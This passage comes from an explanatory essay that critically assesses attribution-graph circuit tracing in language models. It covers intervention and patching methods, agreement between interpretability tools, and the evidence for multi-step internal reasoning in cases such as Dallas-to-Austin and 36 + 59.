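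Showing that a model reasons in several steps requires ruling out a direct association between the prompt and the answer. CLTs tend to hide intermediate steps, so if a CLT graph shows one, such as Texas between Dallas and the state's capital, that bias is unlikely to have produced it. For the same reason, a CLT graph that runs straight from the prompt to the answer is only weak evidence that the model took no steps in between.

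## What interventions and agreement between methods can confirm

To test whether an attribution graph describes the underlying model, researchers change something inside that model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. A typical prediction is that feature A activates feature B, B activates feature C, and C raises the score of a token X. If so, suppressing A should weaken B, which should weaken C and lower X's score. The effect on B is weaker evidence than the effects on C and X, because it follows almost automatically from the way researchers set up the experiment.

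### Two ways to patch a feature

Researchers alter a feature by patching, which overwrites some of the model's internal values while it runs. Patching a cross-layer feature requires care because the feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 1 and 2, and in the underlying model the layer-2 MLP writes its part in response to what the layer-1 MLP wrote. Subtracting the layer-1 part already makes the layer-2 MLP write less, so subtracting the layer-2 part as well removes the same contribution twice.

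Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, take the MLP outputs from an ordinary run, and adjust them by the change in A's contribution. They fix the MLP outputs in that range at the adjusted values and let later MLPs compute as usual. They hold attention patterns at their recorded values throughout.

Suppose feature A reads at layer 1, feature B at layer 3 and feature C at layer 6. A has an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to B, so it contributes 1.0 to B's activation of 3. If a researcher sets A to −2 in layers 1 and 2, its contribution falls from 1.0 to −1.0, and B falls from 3 to 1. If the virtual weight from B to C is 0.8, C's activation should fall by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

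The result depends on where the range ends. If the researcher extends it to layer 5, B still falls to 1, but the MLPs in layers 3 to 5 cannot change their outputs in response, so the change in B cannot reach C. Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range, so B's new value can affect later features. This captures the knock-on effects, but the transcoder computes them, and errors accumulate as it encodes and decodes again at every layer.

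| Patch on A | What changes B | What carries the change from B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained, layers 1–2 | The injected change | The underlying model's MLPs |
| Constrained, layers 1–5 | The injected change | Nothing, since the MLPs in between stay fixed |
| Iterative, layers 1–5 | The injected change | The transcoder |

Only the short constrained patch tests whether the underlying model takes the step from B to C.

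### Guaranteed effects and real tests

The transcoder computes B's activation from the residual stream, so it is not a value inside the underlying model. In the experiment, the researcher adds one known vector to the stream and measures the result along another, with the attention patterns and MLPs between them held fixed. The change in B therefore has to match the edge in the graph, apart from some rescaling by the normalisation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on B comes "for free". A transcoder with random encoder and decoder vectors would also pass this test, just as any transcoder matches the output on the unaltered prompt once its errors are added back.

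The predicted effect on C may not occur, because the MLPs in layers 3, 4 and 5 receive the altered stream and compute their real outputs. C falls by about 1.6 only if those MLPs respond roughly as the graph predicts. The effect on X is a test for the same reason, with the further advantage that a researcher can read the score of X directly from the model, while measuring C requires the transcoder.

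Even if C falls as predicted, A may have affected it through another feature, D. To test B's role, a researcher has to suppress B alone, or restore B while A stays suppressed and see whether C recovers.

In one case study by Ameisen and colleagues, the small model 18L completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph has one path from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general and another from Jordan's name to basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode greatly lowered the score of "basketball" but affected the other supernode much less, as one would expect if the paths run in parallel. Some of the drop in the score may have been nearly automatic, because both supernodes also have direct edges to the output.

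The other case is 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers correctly. The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size paths stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9 instead, it answered 91. These results support the separation between the paths, but not the explanation that Haiku adds the remaining digit to itself. That would account for the 8 in 98, since 9 + 9 is 18, but it predicts 92 in the second test, since 6 + 6 is 12.

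### The researcher's freedom

Ameisen and colleagues often had to suppress a feature past zero, to a negative multiple of its original activation, before the output changed meaningfully. In the acronym example, multiplying the "say _A" supernode by −1 had only a minor effect on the score of "DAG", while multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. They suspect that their patches capture only part of each mechanism, which is plausible because several features often do the same job and a patch covers only some of the layers a feature writes to.

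A transcoder feature never has a negative activation in ordinary use, so multiplying its activation by −5 may put the model into a state that no prompt would produce. If the answer changes, the experiment shows that the feature's direction can affect the answer. That is a weaker finding than showing that the model relies on the feature at its normal strength.

The researchers also choose which layers to patch. For each supernode in the acronym example, they tried different end layers for the patching range and reported the one with the largest effect on the output. If five ranges lowered a score by 2, 5, 9, 30 and 4 per cent, the reported effect would be 30 per cent, although the average is 10. Reporting every range would be more informative, because the graph also predicts how the effect should vary with the end layer. Because the "Analytics" supernode acts on "DAG" mostly through features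 in layer 13 and beyond, its effect should level off before layer 13 and then shrink as longer ranges hold more of the relevant MLPs fixed.

Researchers usually decide which features belong to a supernode and then patch them all at once, and some of those features may do nothing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes published in May, describes two features that were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both respond to the word "green" in similar texts and promote tokens related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

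The feature that changed the answer leads to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the other leads mainly to features for the hexadecimal codes computers use to specify colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. If both features were in one "green" supernode, patching it on the question about grass would change the answer, and the finished diagram would attribute the change to both features.

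To test whether connections help in general, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer on a given prompt. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the candidates, and scored the correct feature's position from 0 (first) to 1 (last). Random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information given about each feature | Average position of the right one |
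|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts, plus features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

With only the standard descriptions, Opus did little better than chance. The researchers made the test hard by picking features that look alike, and they used only ten groups. Still, researchers commonly use these descriptions to label features and form supernodes.

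A good control would reduce the effect of all these choices. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses random sets of features from outside every labelled supernode, matched to the supernode's size and spread over layers. The comparison shows whether the effect depends on the concept or whether disturbing any similar set of features would produce it. A researcher who searches for the best layers and strength for the supernode should run the same search for the random set.

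### How well the graph predicts effects

Case studies involve many choices, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran more systematic tests. On 20 prompts, they set each feature in the graph to zero in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's influence in the graph, which counts all paths to the output, predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports using influence for pruning.

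For each pair of features, they then removed the earlier feature's contribution from three layers, starting with the one it reads from, and recorded the relative change in the later feature. The Spearman correlation between influence and effect averaged 0.72, where 1 means that both rank the pairs in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Relatively few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or the reverse.

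A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graph identifies the connections that matter, but it doesn't show that the graph distinguishes activation from suppression. Influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute size of each effect. The correlation also includes direct connections, where agreement is nearly automatic.

A ranking can also be fairly good when the individual predictions are poor, if the effects span a wide enough range. *DifFRACT* reports a similar test on its image generator, with results comparable to the 0.72. The predicted influences spanned a factor of about 100 and the actual effects a factor of 1,000 or more, but pairs with nearly the same predicted influence could differ tenfold or more in their actual effect.

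The most demanding test compares the local replacement model as a whole with the underlying model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both and compared how the internal activations shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The figures fit together, since for two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8, the squared distance is

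1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

The predicted shift could therefore be about the right size and still point some 37 degrees away from the real one.

With each further layer, the predicted shift becomes gradually less accurate in direction and can become wildly wrong in size, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect the cause is the frozen normalisation, which cannot adjust when a disturbance makes the stream larger. PLTs predicted direction about as accurately as CLTs. Their squared error was lower one layer after the disturbance, but errors then built up slightly faster in the largest PLTs.

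These results seem at odds with the case studies, where the predicted effects usually appeared. Part of the explanation is that the case studies ask for much less. Suppose a supernode has six features, and the graph predicts that suppressing each will lower the score of the answer by 1. If the effects simply add up, the results might look like this:

| | Six features | Whole supernode |
|---|---|---|
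| Predicted drop | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6.0 |
| Actual drop | 0.2, 2.1, −0.3, 1.6, 0.4, 1.8 | 5.8 |

The prediction for the supernode is off by only 3 per cent because the errors for its single features largely cancel. One feature has more than twice the predicted effect, and another works in the opposite direction. If the researcher checks only whether the score falls, any positive total counts as a success.

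Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse". They write that, ideally, one could predict the effect of any feature at any layer on any other. Their evidence supports claims that one group of features contributes to another a few layers later. It gives much less support to the exact weight of an edge or to a chain that spans many layers.

### Hacking's argument about microscopes

*Experimental Questions* (Franklin, 1993), a review essay on experiment, opens with a question the philosopher Ian Hacking asked in 1981, "Do we see through a microscope?" The worry is that a structure in the image may come from the instrument. As late as the 1860s, microscopists seriously debated whether certain globules, which turned out to be artefacts, were part of living tissue.

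In his 1983 chapter *Microscopes*, Hacking defends the modern microscope on two main grounds, one of which is intervention. A biologist can inject fluid into a particular part of a cell and watch the glass needle go through the cell wall. Hacking argues that people learn to see with a microscope by doing things with it, much as they learn to see in depth by moving around.

The other ground is agreement between instruments. An electron microscope shows small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. To find out whether the dots were artefacts, researchers placed slices of platelets on a metal grid with a letter in each square. They photographed the slices with an electron microscope, stained them, and photographed the same squares with a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same arrangement in both sets of photographs. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing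 in common physically, so Hacking says it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false pattern. His mentor Richard Skaer had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but changed his mind within five minutes of seeing the pictures.

This argument neither requires nor provides a theory of what dense bodies are. Hacking says biologists need biochemistry for that. He also doesn't think agreement between methods is conclusive. On a hot day, dark patches on a road may look like puddles from several angles and still be an illusion.

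Interventions in circuit tracing are an imperfect counterpart to the biologist's needle. The biologist makes the needle and knows what it is without relying on the image of the cell. In circuit tracing, the transcoder supplies both the direction to change and most of the measurements of the result. Effects on the model's output are particularly valuable because they can be measured without the transcoder.

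### How independent the methods are

Agreement between two methods supports a finding only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each method shows a false intermediate step on 10 per cent of prompts. If their errors are independent, both show a false step on only 1 per cent. If the errors come from a shared bias, they may coincide on the full 10 per cent, in which case the second method catches none of them.

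| Units | Trained to be sparse? | What they have to reproduce | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT features | Yes | Outputs of several MLPs | Yes |
| PLT features | Yes | Output of one MLP | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Yes | The activations themselves | Yes |
| MLP neurons | Not by the researcher | Nothing; they belong to the model | None |

CLTs and PLTs are closely related. Researchers train both to be sparse on the same kind of data, and label their features in the same way. Sparse autoencoders are also trained to be sparse, but with a different target. Neurons are the most independent of the four, since nobody trains them to make a graph readable.

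The form of the units can also force agreement. Addition provides an example. A transcoder feature or an ordinary ReLU neuron adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. When two numbers x and y arrive separately, the sum before the threshold has the form u(x) + v(y), one part for each number. It follows that

sum for (1, 4) + sum for (2, 3) = sum for (1, 3) + sum for (2, 4)

because both sides equal u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4). If a unit is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No single unit can therefore detect "the total is 5" in one step. Ameisen and colleagues explain in this way why their graphs contain features for particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9, before the features for the sum. If PLTs and neurons also showed such an intermediate step, the agreement would partly reflect their common form. The step may still be real, since the same limit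 applies to the model's own neurons.

The methods also share software. Draye and colleagues train their own CLTs but use Hanna and colleagues' library to compute graphs and run interventions, so a mistake in that library would affect both. Goodfire, an interpretability company, and EleutherAI, a research group, wrote separate implementations, which protect against programming errors but not against a flaw in the method itself.

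The best evidence from a different kind of unit comes from Arora and colleagues, whose circuit for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B needed only about 200 MLP neurons. They tested the circuit in the model itself, setting all other MLP neurons to their average activation, so there were no reconstruction errors to add back.

That result depended on how Arora and colleagues chose the neurons. With an older attribution method, neurons needed larger circuits than autoencoder features did, and the gap closed only when they switched to another method, RelP. They also criticise an earlier comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, in which CLTs and PLTs clearly beat neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had set every neuron below a certain activation to zero. Arora and colleagues argue that a fair test would keep the tracing method and replace the CLT features with neurons.

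They then traced how the chat version of the same Llama model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The tracing returned 257 neurons for this question, from which they selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six clusters: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The clusters match the groups of features that the CLT study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found. Steering five of the six clusters changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but steering the "state" cluster did not.

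This agreement is impressive because both the model and the units were different. But the researchers knew the six categories before they picked 23 neurons out of 257, whereas Skaer had expected the dots to disappear. They also chose a strength between −4 and 4 for each cluster. In a further experiment, which left less room for choice, they took the neuron with the highest attribution in the "say a capital" cluster and varied its strength in fixed steps from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions in their set. In most cases, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state. This result, obtained without a transcoder, is strong evidence that a single neuron helps to turn a state into its capital.

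In their joint report of August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also collect replications on small open models. The graphs were generally sensible and reproduced many of the original findings, though some parts were uninterpretable. Among the new results, researchers found features in Llama 3.2 1B that track where a clause ends. After "Because the suspect changed the file", a reader cannot yet tell whether the clause is finished. Intervening on these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

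Other findings may be artifacts of the transcoder. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to combine features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with a dedicated feature for the whole rhyme. The joint report leaves open whether the model combines these rough rules or the transcoder has split one rule into pieces. Finding the same features with a second transcoder would not settle the question if it also tends to split features.

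These replications show that the method works for other researchers and on other models, but Hacking's argument requires two instruments pointed at the same spot, which the lettered grid made possible. The equivalent here would be to apply two unrelated methods to the same model and prompt. The graphs for the MIT License came close to this test, since they described the same model on the same text, but they disagreed with each other.

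### Calibration on known mechanisms

In Hacking's argument, the grid also serves to calibrate microscopes, because people know what it looks like before they magnify it. A manufacturer draws it large in ink, shrinks it photographically and deposits metal on the result. A microscope passes the test if it shows the right letters in the right squares. Agreement between instruments is a weaker check, since two biased instruments can agree with each other and both fail to show the grid.

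Lange and colleagues came closest to such a grid with a toy network they built by hand, where the PLTs passed and the CLT failed. For trained language models, the best substitute is a mechanism that researchers have already worked out using other methods.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies circuit tracing to a mechanism already known in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number greater than 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found MLP neurons that together promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with about 590,000 features, built a graph for this prompt and selected the features with the strongest edges to the likely answers. They then varied the starting year over about 100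 prompts and measured how each feature affected the score of every possible answer.

The broad outline was right. Many features led from the starting year to the end of the prompt, and the most influential ones promoted larger numbers. In ordinary text, these features were also active just before larger numbers in a sequence. The details fit less well:

| When the feature contributes | What it promotes | Fit with the known mechanism |
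|---|---|---|
| For all starting years, with no clear pattern | Years above 12, especially above 60 | Partial; it can promote 62 after 90 |
| Starting years 6 to 14 | Years from about 10 to 30 | Right, but only in a narrow range |
| Starting year 11 only | Years around 11 | Looks like a special case |
| Starting years below 27 | Small numbers | Opposite |
| Odd starting years | Even numbers | No clear counterpart |

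The last of these features also activates on phrases such as "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general. It ranked sixth of 146 features for the answer "20", although whether a number is even is irrelevant to whether it is greater than 11.

A researcher with only this graph might conclude that GPT-2 relies on a collection of special cases, but the neurons found in 2023 suggest a more general rule. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues say the narrow features probably result from training for sparsity, which also produced the lookup tables in the toy networks. The comparison is not quite fair to the CLT, however. Goodfire selected features using a single prompt and looked only at the last position, while the earlier study combined many prompts. The method for measuring a feature's effect on the answers was also designed for neurons, which write to one layer. The 2023 account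 is also a partial explanation that researchers inferred, so it is a less certain standard than a manufactured grid.

Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues note that attribution graphs for addition don't seem to recover this structure and instead show features for particular combinations of digits. They attribute this to training, which rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not its geometry. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since Ameisen and colleagues see their features as more and less precise versions of the same calculation. Even so, graphs for single sums can fail to show a pattern that connects all the sums.

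Researchers can also deliberately create a known mismatch between a model and its replacement. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) does this by changing a fact stored in a language model with an editing method called MEMIT and leaving the CLT unchanged. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, while the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. On prompts about neighbouring facts, neither changed much. The replacement score is therefore much more sensitive to this kind of mismatch than the completeness score. The mismatch is detectable because the edit changes the MLP outputs. Neither score would detect a wrong mechanism that left those outputs intact.

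## The claim that models reason in several internal steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues claim that it takes two steps while computing that one word, first representing Texas and then combining this with the request for a capital to reach Austin. They say this "genuine two-step reasoning" exists alongside a shortcut, a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. They also say that Haiku routinely reasons in this way, but they offer their case studies as existence proofs, which can't show how often it happens.

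### From Dallas to Austin

The graph has two main paths. In one, features for "Dallas" and, to a lesser extent, "state" activate features for Texas. In the other, features for "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through a "say Austin" group. The shortcut is a separate edge that runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

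The labels are approximate. Each feature in the Texas group responds to a particular Texas-related context, and the researchers grouped them because they have Texas in common on this prompt. One of the "say Austin" features is active on landmarks in central Texas.

To test the graph, the researchers set each group in turn to minus two times its normal activation inside Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues report these effects:

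| Group inhibited | Effect on other groups | Haiku's likeliest answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Austin 98% |
| Dallas | Texas and "say Austin" vanish | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
| Texas | "Say Austin" falls to 21% | No clear answer; Austin 6% |
| Capital | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" fall | Texas 66% |
| Say a capital | "Say Austin" falls to 18% | Texas 76% |
| State | Moderate drops in several groups | Austin 91% |

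The "capital" result is the most informative because, without the request for a capital, Haiku gives the intermediate answer, "Texas", which we would not expect from a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. The "state" features look like a step in the reasoning but hardly affect the answer, much like the "state" neurons in Llama.

The researchers then tried to replace the intermediate step. They found features for California on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and added the California features at double strength, Haiku answered "Sacramento" with 97 per cent probability. Features for Georgia, also at double strength, produced "Atlanta" with 78 per cent probability. This is better evidence than inhibition alone, because most disturbances that ruin an answer would not turn it into the capital of the state the researchers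 had chosen.

Features for places that are not US states needed eight times their normal strength. Haiku then answered Victoria for British Columbia (92 per cent), Beijing for China (66 per cent) and Constantinople for the Byzantine Empire (93 per cent). Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt, which asks about a state. These swaps are weaker evidence of how Haiku normally works, since ordinary text is unlikely to make a feature eight times as active as usual.

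### The same question in other models

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* studied the Dallas and Oakland prompts in Gemma 2 2B, using an open CLT. Its method runs the model on short test sentences such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas", records where each feature is most active, and uses fixed rules to group the features. Features that peak on "Texas" in varied sentences form a Texas group, and features that peak on "is" just before "Austin" form a "say Austin" group. The result resembles the circuit in Haiku. A person still approves the list of concepts, but a researcher has less room to draw the expected diagram than when sorting features by hand.

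On the Dallas prompt, the grouped features alone had a replacement score of 0.57 and a completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.72 and 0.90 for the full graph. About 64 per cent of features carried over from one city's prompt to the other's. The overlap was 80 to 92 per cent in the early layers and at most about half in the late ones. A shared procedure applied to different content would produce this pattern, but so might two memorised answers to questions with the same wording.

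The neuron circuit that Arora and colleagues traced in Llama 3.1 8B also contains a Texas step. When they suppressed its two Texas neurons, Llama named the capitals of other states. In Haiku, suppressing "Dallas" had that effect, while suppressing "Texas" produced no clear answer. The two models seem to share the intermediate step, but not all the details around it.

### Adding 36 and 59

In the other well-known case, the intermediate results are properties of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku computes different properties of the sum 36 + 59 in parallel.

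One path handles the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a lookup feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which activates a feature for sums that end in 5. A lookup feature works like an entry in an addition table, linking a property of the two inputs to a property of the result. Another path handles magnitude, leading through a lookup feature for "about 36 plus about 60" to a feature for sums near 92. A third path has a precision between those two.

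Neither the last digit nor the rough size is enough to give the answer, but together they are:

| Candidate | Ends in 5? | Distance from 92 |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | Yes | 7 |
| 92 | No | 0 |
| 95 | Yes | 3 |
| 105 | Yes | 13 |

This works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85 than to 95.

The interventions support the division into paths, although the resulting answers follow no obvious rule. Suppressing the 6 gave 98 and suppressing the 9 gave 91, and Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into such "numerology". The reverse test also fits the division, since suppressing the low-precision input features weakened the magnitude path but did not affect the last-digit path.

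Replacing a lookup feature gave a cleaner result than suppressing one. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in some academic citations. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Haiku predict the year 1995, because the volumes count up from 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. The lookup account predicted this final digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, even though the researchers had developed the account from sums, a very different kind of text.

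A longer calculation is closer to the Dallas case. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 make the output "9" more likely, but combined with signs that another operation follows, they also activate features that use the 9 to reach 27.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph shows no carrying, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku lacks insight into its own method. This conclusion depends partly on the absence of carrying from a CLT graph, and CLTs are prone to leaving steps out.

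### Visible steps and missing steps

The bias of CLTs towards skipping steps suggests an argument for giving visible and missing steps different weight:

1. A CLT often hides a step that the underlying model takes.
2. A CLT rarely shows a step that the underlying model doesn't take.
3. A step in a CLT graph is therefore strong evidence that the model takes it, while a missing step is only weak evidence that the model doesn't.

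The toy network and the comparisons with PLTs give some support to the first premise, but the conclusion depends just as much on the second. Suppose a model takes an intermediate step on half of all prompts, and its CLT shows that step in 60 per cent of those cases. How far one can trust the graph then depends on how often the CLT shows a step that isn't there:

| CLT shows a false step | Chance that a visible step is real | Chance that a missing step is really absent |
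|---|---|---|
| In 5% of cases without one | 92% | 70% |
| In 30% | 67% | 64% |
| In 60% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, a step's appearance in the graph deserves much more trust than its absence. In the last row, the graph is no better than chance, although the CLT hides as many steps as in the first. Nobody has measured the rate of false steps in a language model.

The risk of seeing steps that the model doesn't take is probably not negligible. A transcoder can split one rule into several features, as may have happened with the rhymes for "bent", and a researcher can give a group of loosely related features a name that makes it look like a step. The choice of published cases adds to the risk, because they come from the roughly one quarter of prompts where the researchers found the graph satisfying, and a tidy chain of steps is more satisfying than a messy graph. The bias against intermediate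 steps therefore makes the Texas features somewhat more credible, but the successful swap is stronger evidence for them.

The same reasoning weakens the case that the model doesn't carry when it adds, though an intervention again supports that case. In the school method, the tens digit depends on whether the ones digits produce a carry. Suppressing the last-digit features left the magnitude path mostly intact, which fits two parallel paths better than it fits carrying.

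### When the shortcut does the work

Even a real intermediate step may contribute little to the answer. Suppose that the direct path from Dallas adds 3 to the score of "Austin", that the Texas features add 1.5, and that California features at normal strength would add 1.5 to "Sacramento":

| Condition | Austin | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 0 |
| Texas set to zero | 3 | 0 |
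| Texas at −2×, California at +2× | 3 − 3 = 0 | 3 |

In this example, the shortcut supplies two thirds of Austin's score and would produce the right answer without the Texas features. The swap still produces Sacramento because the researcher has pushed the Texas features below zero and doubled the California features. A successful swap therefore shows that the model can use the intermediate step, but not how much it relies on that step in an ordinary run.

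Inhibition at minus two has the same weakness. Haiku's probability for "Austin" fell to 6 per cent when the researchers inhibited the Texas features, but the same inhibition would also reduce Austin's score to zero in the example. Setting the Texas features to zero would be more informative, and so would blocking the direct path from Dallas while leaving the Texas features unchanged. Both tests would still depend on the features capturing everything Haiku represents about Texas.

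The distinction matters most when the two routes lead to different answers, as they can after someone edits one of the two facts. A model that relies on the shortcut will still give the memorised answer. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of multi-step reasoning, describes research that traced failures of such edits to "shortcut neurons", which link the first entity directly to the last.

### Intermediate steps without transcoders

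Recent studies have looked for intermediate steps using lenses, which turn a vector from the residual stream into a ranking of words. The logit lens applies the model's final readout to a vector from an earlier layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first multiplies the vector by a matrix that estimates the average effect, over many texts, of changes at that layer on the model's later outputs. Neither lens requires a transcoder or a sparsity penalty.

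Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, used both lenses on the Dallas question in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The J-lens ranked "Texas" highly at the word "Dallas" from layer 6. At the last word of the prompt, "Texas" appeared at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26. The researchers then replaced the part of the vector at "Dallas" that pointed towards Texas with a component four times as large pointing towards California. The answer changed from Austin (92 per cent probability) to Sacramento (89 per cent).

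They repeated the swap on other questions that Gemma had answered correctly. It produced the new state's capital in 92 per cent of 40 pairs, and the equivalent swap for countries worked in 98 per cent. Random edits never worked. Swapping the city instead worked less often, in 65 per cent of pairs for states and 85 per cent for countries, which suggests that later layers use the state more than the city. Gemma answered only 25 of the 46 original questions about US states correctly, and most of its wrong answers named the state instead of its capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa.

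This is close to the test that Hacking's argument calls for, since it finds the same kind of step with a quite different instrument. It doesn't fully match his case, because the model is Gemma rather than Haiku and the researchers knew which step to look for. The fourfold strength also leaves it unclear how much Gemma normally relies on the state.

A visible step can also be misleading. "Texas" is readable at the last word as well as at "Dallas", but swapping the state at the last word gave the new state's capital in at most 8 per cent of pairs. On the Dallas question, the swap made Gemma answer "California". The model had apparently already used the copy at the city's position, so the copy at the last word played little part in finding the capital.

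The results for world capitals are more puzzling. In 77 per cent of these cases, the J-lens found the capital at the last word no later than the country, as expected if the model used a memorised shortcut. Yet swapping the country changed the answer almost every time. Perhaps the model has both a shortcut and a slower route through the country, and the swap makes the slower route determine the answer. The order in which words become readable may also not reliably reflect the order of computation. *Opening the Black Box* describes another study in which models represented the intermediate entity when they reasoned in steps and bypassed it when they took a shortcut. The results for capitals suggest that these two cases are not always easy to separate.

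*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the J-lens and applied it to larger Claude models. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy an unrelated sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at one depth and "seven" at a later one, although neither appeared in the text. The paper also reports that when the researchers suppressed the representations the lens picks out, models still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

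The same paper found that a lens can skip steps much as a CLT does. The tuned lens learns to predict a model's final output from its earlier layers, and on problems with silent intermediate steps it tended to "skip ahead" to the answer. In both cases, the training objective favors producing a later result early.

Longer chains of reasoning don't fit a simple picture of one step after another. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four steps. They inserted vectors from one prompt into another and let the model put their content into words. On two-step questions that Llama answered correctly, the intermediate entity became readable at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer, read from the end of the question, at layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate entity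 at 5.6.

Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many loosely associated facts, including possible answers, and that later layers select among them. An answer that is readable early may be only a candidate that later layers check. Still, the result is a reason not to extend the Dallas case to every multi-step question, because a model may use intermediate facts without processing them in the order a person would.

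### Predicting faulty reasoning from graphs

Attribution graphs can also be tested on reasoning that a model writes out, because each written step is either right or wrong. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the graph behind a step can reveal an error. They trained PLTs for Llama 3.1 8B and built a graph for each step in its solutions to Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school-level word problems. A program checked the steps for the two kinds of expression. A larger language model judged the steps for the word problems, and the researchers reviewed a substantial share of its verdicts.

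They reduced each graph to a list of statistics, such as the number of active features, the strength of their activations and the density of connections. A classifier then learned to distinguish wrong steps from right ones. The scores below give the chance, in per cent, that it ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random right one, so 50 is guessing:

| Problems | Best rival method | Trained on the same kind | Trained on one other kind |
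|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 59 | 76 | 46 or 62 |
| Arithmetic | 76 | 92 | 55 or 70 |
| Word problems | 63 | 70 | 44 or 57 |

Despite its impressive arithmetic score, the classifier is far from a practical error detector. To catch 95 per cent of the wrong steps, it would also flag 37 per cent of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80 per cent in word problems. It also transfers poorly between kinds of task, which suggests that it learned the signs of particular mistakes rather than of bad reasoning in general. On arithmetic and word problems, a classifier trained on all three kinds of task did nearly as well as, or slightly better than, classifiers trained on a single kind.

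Predictive success shows that the graphs contain information about errors, but not that they describe the model's mechanism correctly. If wrong steps tended to activate a different number of features, a classifier could detect them by counting features, even if every edge in the graph were wrong. The number of active features did differ between right and wrong steps in the word problems. The statistics also include the model's confidence in its output, which can be measured without a graph.

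Zhao and colleagues removed each group of statistics in turn on the arithmetic problems. Removing the measures of feature activation and influence lowered the score from 92.5 to 88.3, while removing the measures of the graph's shape lowered it only to 90.9. The pattern of connections, which a claim about successive steps depends on, therefore added least. A useful control would be to scramble the edges, recompute all the statistics and see how far the score falls.

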